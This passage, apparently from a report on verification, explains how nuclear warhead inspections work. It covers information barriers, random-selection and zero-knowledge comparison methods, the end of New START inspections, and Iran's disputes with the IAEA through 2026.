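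The United States measured this conflict in 1967. In Field Test 34, American teams played foreign inspectors who had to tell real nuclear weapons from fakes during a demonstration of weapon destruction. *Verifying Warhead Dismantlement* (Cliff, Elbahtimy and Persbo) reports that teams with little access were mostly guessing, and that inspectors would have needed complete access to be reasonably certain. Yet even the lowest level of access exposed many classified details. The teams picked up 56 percent of the information exposed to them, and seemed to miss the rest because they lacked training.

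### An open measurement in the Black Sea

In 1989 the Soviet Union wanted START to limit nuclear cruise missiles on ships, and the United States argued that nobody could verify such a limit. To show that verification was possible, the Soviet Union invited five American scientists aboard the cruiser Slava that July. They came through the Natural Resources Defense Council, a private environmental group. Their leader, Thomas Cochran, said the US government had discouraged the trip because it did not want Soviet scientists to ask for a visit to an American warship in return.

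The Slava carried one nuclear warhead for the experiment, on an anti-ship missile in its launch tube. The Americans placed their own gamma-ray detector about 70 centimetres from the warhead's centre and ran it for about 20 minutes. Radioactive isotopes emit gamma rays at characteristic energies, and the recorded spectrum had clear peaks for uranium-235 and plutonium-239. It also indicated that the uranium was highly enriched and had come from reprocessed reactor fuel. The Americans did not need these details to confirm that a warhead was there.

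Most analysts think this single reading gave away no sensitive design details. According to Cochran, the scientists took only one reading because several at different distances could have revealed more, perhaps including how far apart the warhead's two stages were.

Soviet scientists tried to detect the warhead from further away. A gamma-ray detector on a nearby ship failed. A helicopter with a neutron detector flew past at 30 and 80 metres and detected a neutron source in the right part of the cruiser, but its readings did not show what kind of warhead it was. Cliff and colleagues describe the visit as the first time foreign scientists took radiation measurements of an operational nuclear warhead. The governments did not build on the visit. They left these missiles out of START and in 1990 agreed on a limit of 880 long-range ones, with annual declarations.

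### Attributes and templates

An information barrier would have let the Slava's crew keep the full recording secret. Behind the barrier, a processor compares the measurement with an agreed standard, and only the outcome reaches the inspectors. *Authentication of Monitoring Systems for Non-Proliferation and Arms Control* (Kouzes and Fuller, 2001) describes devices with two modes. In open mode, the inspectors see all the data from an unclassified test source. In secure mode, which the parties use for the secret object, the inspectors see only whether the object passed.

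The agreed standard can be a list of attributes, or properties the object should have. MacArthur, Hauck and colleagues list examples such as the presence of nuclear material, a mass above a threshold, or a plutonium isotope ratio below a threshold in *Random Selection as a Confidence Building Tool*. Using thresholds keeps the exact measurements secret. Suppose the parties agree that weapons plutonium should have less than one atom of plutonium-240 for every ten of plutonium-239. If the true ratio is 0.06, the light turns green and the inspectors learn only that the ratio is below 0.1.

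A loose threshold reveals less but is easier to exploit. If a warhead contains 4 kilograms of plutonium and the threshold is 2, the state could submit an object with half the plutonium and keep the rest. A threshold of 3.9 kilograms would prevent that, but inspectors would then learn roughly how much plutonium a warhead contains. Attributes are also weak evidence that the plutonium is part of a weapon, since a plain lump of the right size and composition would pass.

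The other option is a template, a measurement of a reference warhead that the device compares with a measurement of the inspected object. Kouzes, Bratcher and colleagues (2001), in *Authentication Procedures*, note that such a device can report whether two sets of readings are similar without analysing the physics. A template makes it harder to pass off a lump of plutonium as a warhead, but it is itself secret, and the parties need one for each type of warhead. They also have to decide how much difference to tolerate, because two genuine warheads of the same type may not be exactly alike.

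*Experimental demonstration of an isotope-sensitive warhead verification technique using nuclear resonance fluorescence* (2017) lists three requirements for a good method. It should clear every real warhead, flag every fake, and, if the inspected party is honest, reveal nothing except whether the object is genuine.

None of this helps if the reference is a fake. Marleau, Brubaker and colleagues, in *Zero Knowledge Protocol*, point out that a hundred matching objects could all match an empty container. The usual proposal is to take the reference from a deployed missile that the inspectors choose, assuming that a state would not arm its own forces with dummies. If one of 50 warheads were a dummy, a random choice would pick it only 2 percent of the time. The inspectors would then have to keep the reference sealed and watched from the missile onward. The 2017 paper leaves the problem open because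 a full solution would require classified knowledge of how a country handles its stockpile.

### Two government projects

The IAEA, Russia and the United States worked on attribute measurement in the Trilateral Initiative from 1996 to 2002 so that the agency could check that plutonium and highly enriched uranium withdrawn from weapons programmes did not return to them. Ordinary safeguards instruments would have exposed secret details to the agency's international staff, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids the nuclear powers from helping other states acquire weapons.

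The partners therefore designed attribute systems with information barriers for classified forms of plutonium. NTI's *Information Protection & Information Barriers* lists technical papers on this work. The main attributes were the presence of plutonium, an isotope ratio typical of weapons and a mass above an agreed minimum. The project produced prototypes and a draft legal agreement, but neither country ever submitted classified material for inspection under it. The project suggests that engineers can build such a system, but provides little evidence about whether governments would accept its results.

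In August 2000 the United States demonstrated its own attribute system at Los Alamos, one of its nuclear weapons laboratories. According to Kouzes and colleagues, the demonstration was meant to show that a barrier could allow the necessary measurements without compromising classified information. This addressed the inspected party's need for secrecy. The Americans had designed, built and certified the system themselves, so a foreign inspector would still have had to find out whether its lights showed the true results.

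Britain and Norway began working together in 2007, the first time a nuclear-armed state and a state without nuclear weapons had done such work jointly. In their main exercise, in Norway in 2009, they swapped roles. The Norwegians played a nuclear-armed country dismantling a weapon, and the British played the inspectors. A radioactive cobalt source replaced plutonium, so neither side had real secrets at risk. The inspectors made a familiarisation visit, then returned later to monitor the dismantlement.

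The two countries also developed an information barrier, whose first version recognised cobalt by its gamma rays. The exercise was a good test of seals, escorts and access, and it gave a country without nuclear weapons some experience of the work. It could not test whether the barrier would tell a warhead from a good fake, or whether a nuclear-armed state would trust the device near a real weapon.

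### Who has the device last

Inspectors could learn a great deal about a device by taking it home after the measurement and dismantling it, but the inspected party may never release it, because it may still contain traces of the warhead's radiation data. Examining the device beforehand does not rule out tampering, because whoever holds it last before the measurement could still alter it.

Authentication and certification therefore conflict over which side gets to examine the instrument privately last. Brotz's *Trusting Embedded Hardware and Software in Treaty Verification Systems* treats whoever last had sole control of an instrument as its supplier, even if the instrument was bought from an ordinary shop. The inspected party usually gets the last private examination because it has the secret and owns the building.

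Certification also has to catch unintended leaks. *Authentication and Certification Approaches for Information Barriers* (Tolk, 2007) gives the example of counting time. If a device stops once it has recorded enough radiation, a short measurement suggests a strong source, even though the screen shows only a green light.

In *Simultaneous Authentication and Certification of Arms-Control Measurement Systems* (2012), MacArthur, Hauck and Thron argue that the two sides' needs overlap more than one would expect. Both want a simple, well-documented device with no extra functions. Of 14 design principles, the Los Alamos team thought two mattered only for certification and two only for authentication. Either side can veto the design, and reciprocal inspections discourage abuse.

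In their procedure, the two sides first design the device together. The inspected party then certifies several copies. The inspectors choose one copy at random for the measurement and at least one more to take home, and both sides seal the rest as spares. The inspectors can take apart any copy they take home without exposing secrets, because it has never been near a warhead. Finally, the two sides together test the copy chosen for the measurement and use it.

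The joint test is hard to carry out. A realistic test object would contain kilograms of plutonium, which only the inspected party could provide, and it would be difficult to put one in the device without that party knowing which object it was. An electronic pulse generator could imitate the signals but would not test the detectors. Joint design was also largely untried. The team's best example, an American–Russian attribute system called AVNG, had explored some of the issues but was not truly developed jointly.

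### What random choice can prove

Suppose the inspected party supplies n units, and the inspectors pick one at random to use and take the rest apart. If the inspected party has altered one unit, the alteration goes undetected only if the inspectors pick that unit to use. The probability of this is 1/n, or 10 percent for ten units. If the inspected party has altered more than one, the inspectors will find at least one of them.

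Taking nine units apart is expensive, however, and the Los Alamos procedure requires the inspectors to examine only one. If k of the n units are altered, the chance that the inspectors use an altered unit and examine a sound one is

P = (k/n) × (n − k)/(n − 1)

With ten units, the inspected party does best to alter five, which gives it a 28 percent chance of success.

| Units altered out of ten | Inspectors examine the other nine | Inspectors examine one other | Examination cannot detect the alteration |
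|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 3 | 0% | 23% | 30% |
| 5 | 0% | 28% | 50% |
| 10 | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The middle columns assume that an examination always finds an alteration, but it may miss a well-made hidden switch. Such a switch makes the device behave correctly during tests and give a false answer in use, perhaps after a radio signal or on a certain date. Tolk says that performance testing will not detect one, so examiners have to look for it in the hardware and code, where they may not recognise it.

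Examining more copies does not help much in that case, because a state can put the same trick in all of them. Suppose examiners have a 90 percent chance of recognising a particular alteration, and if they miss it in one copy they will miss it in every copy. A state that alters all ten copies then has a 10 percent chance of going undetected, whether the examiners open one or nine.

The chosen unit can also change after selection. It may stay in the inspected party's building for months while its twin travels to the inspectors' laboratory. Examining the twin is useful only if seals and cameras show that nobody has altered or swapped either unit. The Los Alamos paper on random selection therefore says that the method changes the authentication problem without solving it. Inspectors get more time and better equipment, but they have to keep track of two devices. Small modules are easier to ship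 home than a large detector, but also easier to lose track of.

Random choice can also protect the inspected party when the inspectors supply the device. In *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and an Analog Information Barrier*, Kowitt, Moore and colleagues (2026) suggest that the inspected party pick two units at random to use interchangeably and destructively check the rest. They put the chance of an undetected substitution at 2/[n(n − 1)], or about 2 percent for ten units, which is the probability that both remaining units are altered if the inspectors altered exactly two. If one altered unit were enough to steal useful information, the chance of it escaping the check would be 2/n, or 20 percent, so the 2 percent figure holds only if a single altered unit would be useless or easy to notice.

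### Programmable parts and simpler ones

Programmable electronics are the easiest place to hide a switch, which would also be a problem for governments sharing a computer to examine an AI model. Kowitt and colleagues write that a modern information barrier may contain millions of components about 50 nanometres across, too small for X-ray imaging to resolve. Inspectors also need the software's source code, and they have to show that the program in the device came from that code. Kouzes and Fuller propose that inspectors rebuild the program with the same tools and compare the two versions. Tolk would buy those tools anonymously, in case an adversary had altered the copies meant for the inspectors.

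Brotz proposes checking a new device at every stage of its development. The parties first agree on a complete list of its functions. They then compare the circuit diagram with that list, the electrical connections with the diagram, the board layout with the connections, and the finished board with the layout, looking each time for missing or extra functions. Once they trust a version of the software, they can compare later copies with it bit by bit. The earlier comparisons require more judgement, and some of the tools for them did not exist when he wrote in 2019.

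Another approach is to divide the device between the two sides. *An Architectural Approach to Authentication and Certification of Arms Control Equipment* (Benz and Tolk, 2018) proposes that each side provide the modules it cares about most. *Improving Trust in Information Barriers through Separate Provisioning of Hardware and Firmware* (Brotz, Polack and colleagues, 2024) turns this into a design from Sandia, another American weapons laboratory.

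In the Sandia design, a "red" section handles the secret data and passes a non-secret result to a "black" section, which communicates with the user. The inspected party supplies the red hardware, so it controls every physical path through which secrets might leak. The inspecting party supplies the program that runs on that hardware, so it controls how the device reaches its result. Each side brings its own black section, so neither has to trust the other's display. The inspected party could still try to build hardware that runs the program incorrectly, and the inspecting party could try to smuggle data out in the permitted result, for instance through its timing. But each would have to cheat through a part the other side designed, which is considerably harder than altering a device it built alone.

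Using older electronics avoids some of this work. Kouzes and Fuller suggested in 2001 that an older, simpler processor might be better than a powerful one with many unnecessary features. Later researchers proposed "vintage" devices based on computers of the 1980s, whose designers could not have planned for a future warhead inspection and whose chips have larger parts than modern ones. Someone still has to check the software these devices run.

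Kowitt and colleagues, from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, removed the software. Their information barrier has about 500 separate parts of common types, such as resistors and transistors, which inspectors can X-ray or cut open. Only 15 of them handle the raw signal from the detector. A row of lights shows the result as a binary count.

The device uses a pulsed neutron beam. Slow neutrons reach the detector later than fast ones, so their arrival time gives their energy. Uranium-235 absorbs neutrons especially strongly at 8.8 electronvolts, and neutrons with that energy arrive about 56 microseconds after the pulse. The circuit counts neutrons that arrive between 54 and 58 microseconds, and separately those that arrive between 95 and 105 microseconds, where neither uranium isotope in the test has an absorption peak. It discards everything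 else. The ratio of the first count rate to the second falls as the amount of uranium-235 in the beam rises.

That ratio could reveal something about a warhead, so the team put a uranium foil in the beam. In a real inspection, the inspectors would not know the foil's thickness, so they could not work backwards from the ratio to the warhead. They could still compare two objects, as long as the same foil stayed in place for both.

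In the test, highly enriched uranium stood in for the genuine item and depleted uranium for the fake. The ratios were 0.372 ± 0.008 and 0.482 ± 0.016, a difference of six standard deviations, and two measurements of the enriched uranium on different days agreed. The result is clear, but the comparison was fairly easy because the two objects were simple pieces of metal with very different enrichment. The neutron source was unsteady, and the main result uses only the two days when it was steady. The team has not tested plutonium or a fake with the right material in the wrong shape. Inspectors would also have to authenticate the detector, its power supply and the neutron source, and someone could still introduce an altered component during manufacture or shipping.

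### A match that reveals nothing else

In 2014 Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed a way to compare two warheads without recording secret data that a barrier would have to protect. They borrowed the idea of a zero-knowledge proof from cryptography. Such a proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else.

Physics World's *Nuclear inspection protocol inspired by game of marbles* refers to the usual illustration, in which Alice has two cups of 30 marbles each and wants to prove to Bob that the numbers are equal without revealing them. She privately fills two bags with 70 marbles each. Bob chooses which bag to empty into which cup and counts 100 marbles in both. He would have counted 100 whatever the starting number, so he learns only that the cups started with equal numbers.

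Suppose Alice is cheating and the cups hold 30 and 40. If she fills the bags with 70 and 60, both totals will be 100 if Bob happens to pair the 30 with the 70 and the 40 with the 60. Half the time he will pair them the other way and count 90 and 110. If they repeat the game ten times with new bags, she escapes detection with probability 1/2¹⁰, or about one in a thousand.

The warhead version replaces the marbles with bubbles. Its detectors are tubes of gel full of tiny liquid droplets. A fast neutron can turn a droplet into a visible bubble, which stays until someone pressurizes the tube. A tube can therefore start an inspection with bubbles already in it, and inspectors can count the bubbles without any electronics inside the detector.

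Philippe, Goldston and colleagues (2016), in *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification*, set out the procedure:

1. The inspected party presents n objects that it says are identical. One is the reference warhead. The two sides agree on the total number of bubbles, N, that a detector should contain at the end, and on a statistical test.
2. The inspected party makes the detectors. The inspectors choose which ones to use and can take others home to check.
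3. In private, the inspected party measures how many neutrons pass through each part of a warhead. It then preloads n sets of detectors with the missing bubbles. If 400 bubbles would form behind a certain part and N is 1,000, it preloads 600.
4. The inspectors choose the angle of the objects and the energy of the neutrons. They then assign the preloaded sets to the objects at random.
5. The inspected party exposes the objects to the neutron beam, while both sides use their own instruments to check that the dose is correct.
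6. Both sides count the bubbles. A matching object should give about N everywhere, the same result as an exposure with no object and no preload.
7. The inspectors select some of the used detectors for another exposure, to confirm that they work.

Inspectors must not be able to learn about the warhead even from the random variation in the counts. Neutron counts follow a Poisson distribution, in which the variance equals the average. If the inspected party put exactly 600 bubbles in every preload, the totals would average 1,000 but have a variance of only 400, and inspectors who saw enough of them could work out how many neutrons had come through the warhead. The inspected party therefore makes the preload with a neutron beam too. The preload then has a variance of about 600, so the total has a variance of 1,000 whatever the object looks like.

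The best way to cheat is to present one genuine reference and n − 1 fakes, with one genuine preload and n − 1 preloads made for the fakes. Everything matches if the inspectors happen to assign the genuine preload to the reference, which has probability 1/n. Otherwise at least one object meets the wrong preload, and the test misses this with a probability of at most β. The chance of escaping is therefore no more than

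1/n + β(1 − 1/n)

For ten objects and β = 0.1, this is 0.1 + 0.09, or 19 percent. A second, independent round would reduce it to just under 4 percent.

An earlier computer simulation used a 19-centimetre ball of nested materials that weapons laboratories use to calibrate imaging systems. It suggested that the method would detect if someone removed the tungsten or replaced it with lead. In the physical test, Philippe and colleagues used two-inch cubes of steel and aluminium under a hood, with seven detectors, one angle and one neutron energy. They exposed each arrangement ten times and added up the bubbles, for an N of 1,191.

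The matching arrangement produced totals close to N, and chance alone would produce differences at least as large about 47 percent of the time. Three fakes failed beyond reasonable doubt. One had the pattern reversed, one had an extra steel cube and one was missing a steel cube. In the fourth, an aluminium cube replaced a steel one, and a true match would produce differences at least as large 1.3 percent of the time. This fake would have failed a test with a 5 percent threshold but passed one with a 1 percent threshold. The experiment shows that the principle works on simple objects, but that detecting small substitutions requires more bubbles or more rounds.

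A panel at Sandia had already reviewed the proposal at an exercise in September 2014, described in *Report on a Zero-Knowledge Protocol Tabletop Exercise* (Marleau, Brubaker and colleagues, 2015). Its members liked that the inspectors choose detectors late and thought other methods could do the same. Their most serious objection was that a failed test reveals secrets, because part of the preload is visible in the result if the object does not match it. Philippe and colleagues see this as a deterrent, since a state that cheats risks exposing its own design.

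But an honest state can also fail. Marleau and colleagues note that a warhead slightly out of position would leave a visible outline of its internal edges. If the beam failed to switch on, the inspectors would see the whole preload. Even errors too small to notice in one test could add up over many. The panel suggested pouring all the detectors into a box before counting them, so that nobody could tell which part of the image each came from, but it was not sure this would remove every leak.

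The panel also noted that the reference warhead has to be present at every inspection, and the inspectors must still be confident that it is genuine. A stored template would avoid this need, but somebody would have to guard it. Cryptographers can easily repeat a test thousands of times, but a neutron exposure may take hours.

### Sandia's comparison and the Pantex measurements

Marleau (2025), in Sandia's *COGNIZANT Final Summary Report*, argues that the Princeton and MIT methods both still have a physical information barrier, because inspectors may not look at the preloaded bubbles or measure the foil. The criticism is fair, although foil is much easier to understand than a computer chip.

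Sandia's alternative puts no secret information into the equipment. Two objects stand on opposite sides of a single radiation detector, and a patterned mask turns around the detector. Each open part of the mask is opposite a closed part, so the mask blocks radiation from one object exactly when it lets the matching radiation through from the other. The total radiation detected stays constant, apart from random variation, if the objects are identical, but rises and falls as the mask turns if they differ.

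In the procedure Sandia has tried, inspectors can open the system and examine the detector, motor and mask. They set alarms on a simple counter for the lowest and highest acceptable totals. The inspected party then turns the mask to a series of positions, and at each one the inspectors see whether an alarm has gone off but not the count. Like all template methods, this one has the weakness that one of the objects must be a warhead the inspectors already trust. Marleau warns that small fluctuations could reveal design information if someone saved the data from many measurements.

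The laboratory trials used pairs of moving radiation sources that traced rings. In mismatched pairs, one ring's radius was two centimetres larger than the other's. Sweany, Marleau and colleagues (2025), in *Demonstration and Concept of Operations for a Zero-Knowledge Protocol Passive Imaging Measurement*, report twenty trials and judge the alarm rates high enough to encourage a state to comply. That is a lower standard than catching every fake, and it depends on inspectors being able to repeat the measurement.

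In August 2025 the Sandia team took two versions of the system, one for neutrons and one for gamma rays, to Pantex, the American plant that assembles and dismantles nuclear weapons. They measured two "nuclear explosive-like assemblies", which contain a weapon's nuclear components without the high explosives and electrical parts. Marleau reports that both versions could confirm a match and detect a difference. For the match, the team planned to use two copies of the same assembly if possible, and otherwise to combine two separate measurements of one assembly. Since they measured only two assemblies and used them to show a difference, they probably combined measurements of one assembly for the match. If so, the test showed that the system can match an object to itself, which is easier than matching two separately built warheads of the same type.

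These objects were much closer to real warheads than steel cubes or cobalt, but Americans measured them at an American plant, with no foreign inspectors to convince. The scientists on the Slava, by contrast, measured a complete foreign warhead, but without a barrier. Chinese researchers have also published work on zero-knowledge verification, according to Kowitt and colleagues.

To reduce how often warheads must be measured, *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (2025) proposes that states exchange encrypted records of each warhead's status, several times a day if necessary. Each entry commits the state to its declaration without revealing it, and a mathematical proof shows that the hidden entries obey the treaty's limits. This would make it difficult to change a declaration later, but inspectors would still need some way to check that a numbered container holds a warhead.

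No arms control treaty has adopted any of these methods. Kowitt and colleagues wrote in 2026 that no state had yet tried to confirm the dismantlement of nuclear weapons under an arms control agreement with another state.

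## Disputes, refusals and the end of inspections

Even when both sides trust an instrument, someone has to interpret its readings. Under New START, inspectors did not make that judgment, and inspection reports did not include a finding on whether the inspected party was complying with the treaty. Before a team left a base, its leader and a member of the escort signed a report that gave the type of inspection, the place, what the team had counted and any measurements. They recorded anything they could not resolve as an ambiguity and, under the *Annex on Inspection Activities*, could add complaints about each other's conduct.

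The report was easier to sign because it left out a verdict. An inspector and an escort who disagreed about an object under a cover could still agree on its length. Each government then judged compliance for itself, using satellite images and other intelligence that the team at the base did not have. It could also decide how strongly to protest, as Washington did when it called the CargoScan stand-off an ambiguity.

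### A commission without an arbiter

The two governments took unresolved questions to New START's Bilateral Consultative Commission, which was supposed to meet in private at least twice a year. Much of its business was practical. For example, if one side wanted to fly its inspectors in on a new type of aeroplane and the other objected, the commission had to settle the dispute.

The commission could act only when both delegations agreed. It had no neutral chairman and no outside arbiter, so either side could block an answer it disliked for as long as the treaty lasted. The other side then had to leave the dispute unresolved or withdraw from the treaty on three months' notice.

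The United States and Russia disagreed for five years over American weapons conversions under New START. The United States converted four of the 24 missile tubes on each of its 14 ballistic-missile submarines, along with 41 B-52 bombers, and stopped counting them toward the treaty's limits. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2022), both parties met those limits by the deadline of 5 February 2018. Russia said it could not confirm that the United States had done so, because the Americans might be able to reverse the conversions.

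Jeffrey Lewis, an arms control scholar, gives this complaint some support. In the podcast episode *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026), he says the change to the submarine tubes seemed fairly reversible when he looked into it. The commission never settled the question, and Russia raised it again when it suspended the treaty in 2023.

### A board that votes

The IAEA's Board of Governors can find a state in non-compliance with its safeguards agreement even if that state objects. The Board's member governments decide by majority vote, and they can report the state to the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions. The agency's inspectors and Director General supply the facts, but the finding is a political decision by governments.

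The Board reported Iran to the Security Council in 2006, with Russia and China voting in favour. The Council then ordered Iran to halt certain nuclear work and imposed several rounds of sanctions when Iran refused. In 2011 the Board reported Syria over a suspected secret reactor. Russia and China voted against, and the Council did nothing.

Wasil (2024), in *Do We Want an "IAEA for AI"?*, finds the same dependence on the great powers at the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which verifies the Chemical Weapons Convention. OPCW members suspended some of Syria's privileges in 2021, but Russia protected Syria from stronger measures in the Security Council. A vote therefore helps most when no permanent member wants to shield the accused. It would have achieved little between the United States and Russia, since each could veto any Council action against itself.

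### How New START inspections ended

The two governments stopped sending inspectors in the spring of 2020 because of the pandemic. They were still discussing how to resume when Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022. Western governments responded with sanctions and closed their airspace to Russian aircraft.

On 8 August 2022 Russia announced that it was temporarily exempting all its sites from inspection, under a clause in the treaty's protocol that allowed exemptions "in exceptional cases". As Sleight recounts in *Quit Playing Games with New START*, Russia argued that resuming inspections under the travel restrictions would give the Americans "unilateral advantages". American teams could still reach Russia, but Russian teams had problems with visas and with flights across countries that had closed their airspace.

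The complaint had some basis in the treaty. Under the annex, the inspected party had to give the other side's aircraft standing clearance and approve their flight plans so that teams could arrive on time. But the treaty bound only the United States and Russia, and a Russian aeroplane might also need permission from countries along the way. The annex also made each side pay for servicing its own aircraft, and sanctions may have complicated those payments.

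American officials replied that nothing prevented Russian inspectors from coming. Sleight, who worked for a group that campaigns to abolish nuclear weapons, thought the two sides could and should resolve the problem quickly. Even if Russia was right about the flights, its use of the clause is hard to defend, because it used an exception to exempt every site at once, with no end date.

The commission, which might have dealt with the travel problem, was due to meet in Cairo on 29 November 2022, for the first time in more than a year. Russia postponed the session the day before and never agreed to a new date. On 31 January 2023 the State Department told Congress that Russia was not complying with New START because it had refused inspections by claiming an invalid exemption and had failed to meet in the commission on time.

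Three weeks later, on 21 February, President Vladimir Putin announced that Russia was suspending the treaty. By then travel was a minor part of Russia's case. Putin said that the United States was seeking Russia's strategic defeat and that the West had helped Ukraine attack Russian bomber bases. He called it absurd to expect Russia to let Americans inspect such bases. He also wanted any future agreement to take account of British and French nuclear weapons. Russia promised to stay within the treaty's limits until it expired.

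New START allowed a party to withdraw but had no clause on suspension, and the United States called Russia's suspension legally invalid. But in March 2023 it responded by no longer giving Russia its detailed data on missiles and warheads. From 1 June it also withheld most notifications, revoked the visas of Russian inspectors and aircrew, and cancelled the standing clearance for their aircraft. It said it would reverse these steps if Russia returned to compliance. Russia did not, and without visas or flight clearance its teams could not have entered the United States even if European airspace had been open to them.

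Reciprocity had protected inspections for three decades because each side wanted to keep visiting the other. Once Russia cared more about keeping American inspectors out than about making its own visits, reciprocity no longer gave it a reason to let them back in. The American countermeasures could take away only what Russia had already given up.

### After the treaty

New START expired on 5 February 2026. The treaty allowed only one extension, which the two governments had used in 2021. Putin had offered to keep to its limits for another year, without the inspections. Lewis and Stein discuss a report that American and Russian envoys had reached a handshake deal to observe the limits for six months while they talked about a new treaty. DeCamp (2026) reports in *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'* that American officials denied that such a deal existed.

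In August the Russian newspaper Kommersant reported that Washington had refused to hold talks under current conditions (*Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего*, 2026). On 28 September the Kremlin's spokesman said negotiations should have begun "yesterday". The United States wants China to join a new treaty. China refuses because its arsenal is much smaller, and Russia says that if China joins, Britain and France should too.

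DeCamp found no sign by late September that either side had deployed extra warheads or launchers. The lack of signs is stronger evidence about launchers, which satellites can see, than about warheads. Lewis and Stein expected that American submarines might return to sea with more warheads on their missiles, and Lewis noted that the Russians would not know. Without a treaty, the two governments have no agreed definition of a deployed weapon, so they could agree on what was there and still dispute whether the number was too high.

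### Iran since the June 2025 strikes

Iran was still declaring its enrichment plants when the war of June 2025 began. On 12 June, the day the Board found it in non-compliance, Iran told the agency about a new plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit on 13 June, but Israel started bombing that morning. The United States joined on 22 June, and the strikes destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be working.

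Later that month Iran suspended cooperation with the agency under a new law. Xinhua's *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council* (2026) reports that Iran cited the agency's failure to condemn the attacks and concerns about safety. In September 2025 Iran and the agency agreed in Cairo on how to resume inspections, and that November the IAEA (2025) reported that inspectors had returned to many of the sites that the strikes had missed, but not to the bombed ones. Iran declared the Cairo agreement void after the Board passed another resolution the same week.

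A second war began on 28 February 2026 and brought more strikes on nuclear sites. On 10 June the Board again demanded access but did not take the matter to the Security Council, according to the Associated Press' *UN nuclear watchdog board demands urgent Iran cooperation and access* (2026). Two weeks later Grossi said that inspections were "going to happen" (Euronews' *IAEA chief says inspections of Iran's nuclear sites 'going to happen'*, 2026).

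They had not happened by 9 September, when the Board voted 23 to 3, with eight abstentions, to report Iran to the Security Council. Russia, China and Niger voted against. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) describes action by the Council as unlikely, since Russia and China can veto it. The Council also had less to threaten Iran with than in 2006, because the earlier UN sanctions, lifted under the 2015 nuclear deal, had come back into force in 2025.

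Iran makes two separate arguments. The first is that it cannot do what the agency asks. Its ambassador, Reza Najafi, told the Board that safe access to the bombed sites was "materially impossible". The second, made by a spokesman for Iran's nuclear organisation in the Daily Excelsior's *IAEA must determine independently if damaged Iranian nuclear facilities safe to access*, is that the safeguards agreement "was written for ordinary circumstances" and does not fit plants damaged in a war.

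Grossi answers that Iran cannot decide this alone, and that if a site is too dangerous to enter, inspectors must be able to confirm that for themselves. The agreement supports his position. It stays in force as long as Iran belongs to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and it has no exception for war. It also covers at least some extraordinary events, since Iran must send a special report without delay if an unusual incident may have caused a loss of nuclear material. Iran could write such a report without letting anyone into a damaged tunnel, but according to the Arms Control Association it has refused to give the agency updated reports on its material.

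Iran also argues that access would be dangerous even where it is possible, because the United States keeps threatening to attack again. In November 2026 Iran told the agency that talks on inspections could not resume under those threats, though it declared its "firm commitment" to full safeguards once conditions allowed (Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed*, 2026). The argument is weak legally, but the practical concern is serious because an accurate account of where the uranium is and which machines survived would help anyone choosing targets, and the United States and its allies see the agency's reports.

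That month, the US military made the concern easier to believe by offering up to $20 million for information about the programme's "facilities, equipment, and associated personnel" (Asharq Al-Awsat, *Iran Slams US's 'Repugnant' $20Mn Reward for Nuclear Info*, 2026).

An unlawful attack would not by itself release Iran from its agreement with the agency, because the agency did not carry it out. But one of the states demanding that Iran comply bombed the plants, and Iran's foreign ministry says Iran is not complying because of those attacks. President Masoud Pezeshkian said in September that Iran would accept verification as part of a wider diplomatic agreement. As it did when it removed named inspectors in 2023, Iran is withholding something the agency wants until other governments change their behaviour, but this time its agreement with the agency does not allow it.

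Access had shrunk further by late 2026. Grossi told the Board in November that the only inspections of the previous quarter were at Bushehr, an undamaged nuclear power station (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, 2026). Iran had not said what happened to its highly enriched uranium. According to a confidential agency report, the agency did not know exactly where the new Isfahan plant was or whether it contained nuclear material (Reuters, *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says*, 2026).

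The gap will be hard to fill even if inspectors return, because the agency has lost what it calls continuity of knowledge, the unbroken record that its seals and cameras provided between visits. If inspectors find 400 of the roughly 440 kilograms that Iran had, they will have to work out whether the strikes buried or scattered the rest, or whether somebody moved it.

### What inspectors found and what they missed

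Inspectors have done well at confirming what states declared. American and Soviet teams verified the elimination of the missiles that the INF Treaty banned. In more than 300 inspections under New START, neither the United States nor Russia publicly used a warhead count to accuse the other of exceeding the treaty's limit. This record is consistent with both countries having made honest declarations, but it does not prove that they did.

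Inspectors have also been right in disputes with governments. In early 2003 the IAEA reported that it had found no evidence of a revived nuclear weapons programme in Iraq. The United States and Britain said there was one and invaded, but the American search that followed found none. UNMOVIC, the other UN inspectorate in Iraq, found that one type of Iraqi missile could fly further than the permitted 150 kilometres, and it was supervising the destruction of those missiles when the war began.

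The record is worse for things that a state did not declare.

| Undeclared activity | How it first came to light | What inspectors contributed |
|---|---|---|
| Iraq's nuclear weapons programme before 1991 | Defeat in the Gulf War and the inspections that followed | Missed it on routine visits, then uncovered much of it with wider powers |
| Soviet SS-23 missiles in Eastern Europe | East Germany disclosed its own in 1990 | None |
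| North Korean plutonium production | IAEA samples in 1992 | Showed that North Korea had separated plutonium more often than it admitted |
| Iran's Natanz enrichment plant | An exiled opposition group revealed it in 2002 | Confirmed it on a visit in 2003 |
| Syria's suspected reactor | Israel bombed it in 2007 | Found uranium particles in 2008 |
| Russia's 9M729 missile | American intelligence | None, because INF inspections had ended in 2001 |

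North Korea is the only case in which routine inspectors found the first solid evidence. The Iraqi case is the most embarrassing. The IAEA regularly inspected declared uranium at Tuwaitha while Iraq did secret weapons work in the same complex, in buildings that inspectors had no right to enter. The table lists famous cases, so it exaggerates the failures. It would not include a state that gave up a secret project because it feared inspectors.

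Inspectors were often better at following up tips than at finding leads themselves. Environmental samples have been especially useful, because tiny particles of uranium can survive a clean-up. ABC News' *UN nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the UN Security Council* (2026) attributes the September referral to Iran's failure to cooperate over the traces found at its undeclared sites.

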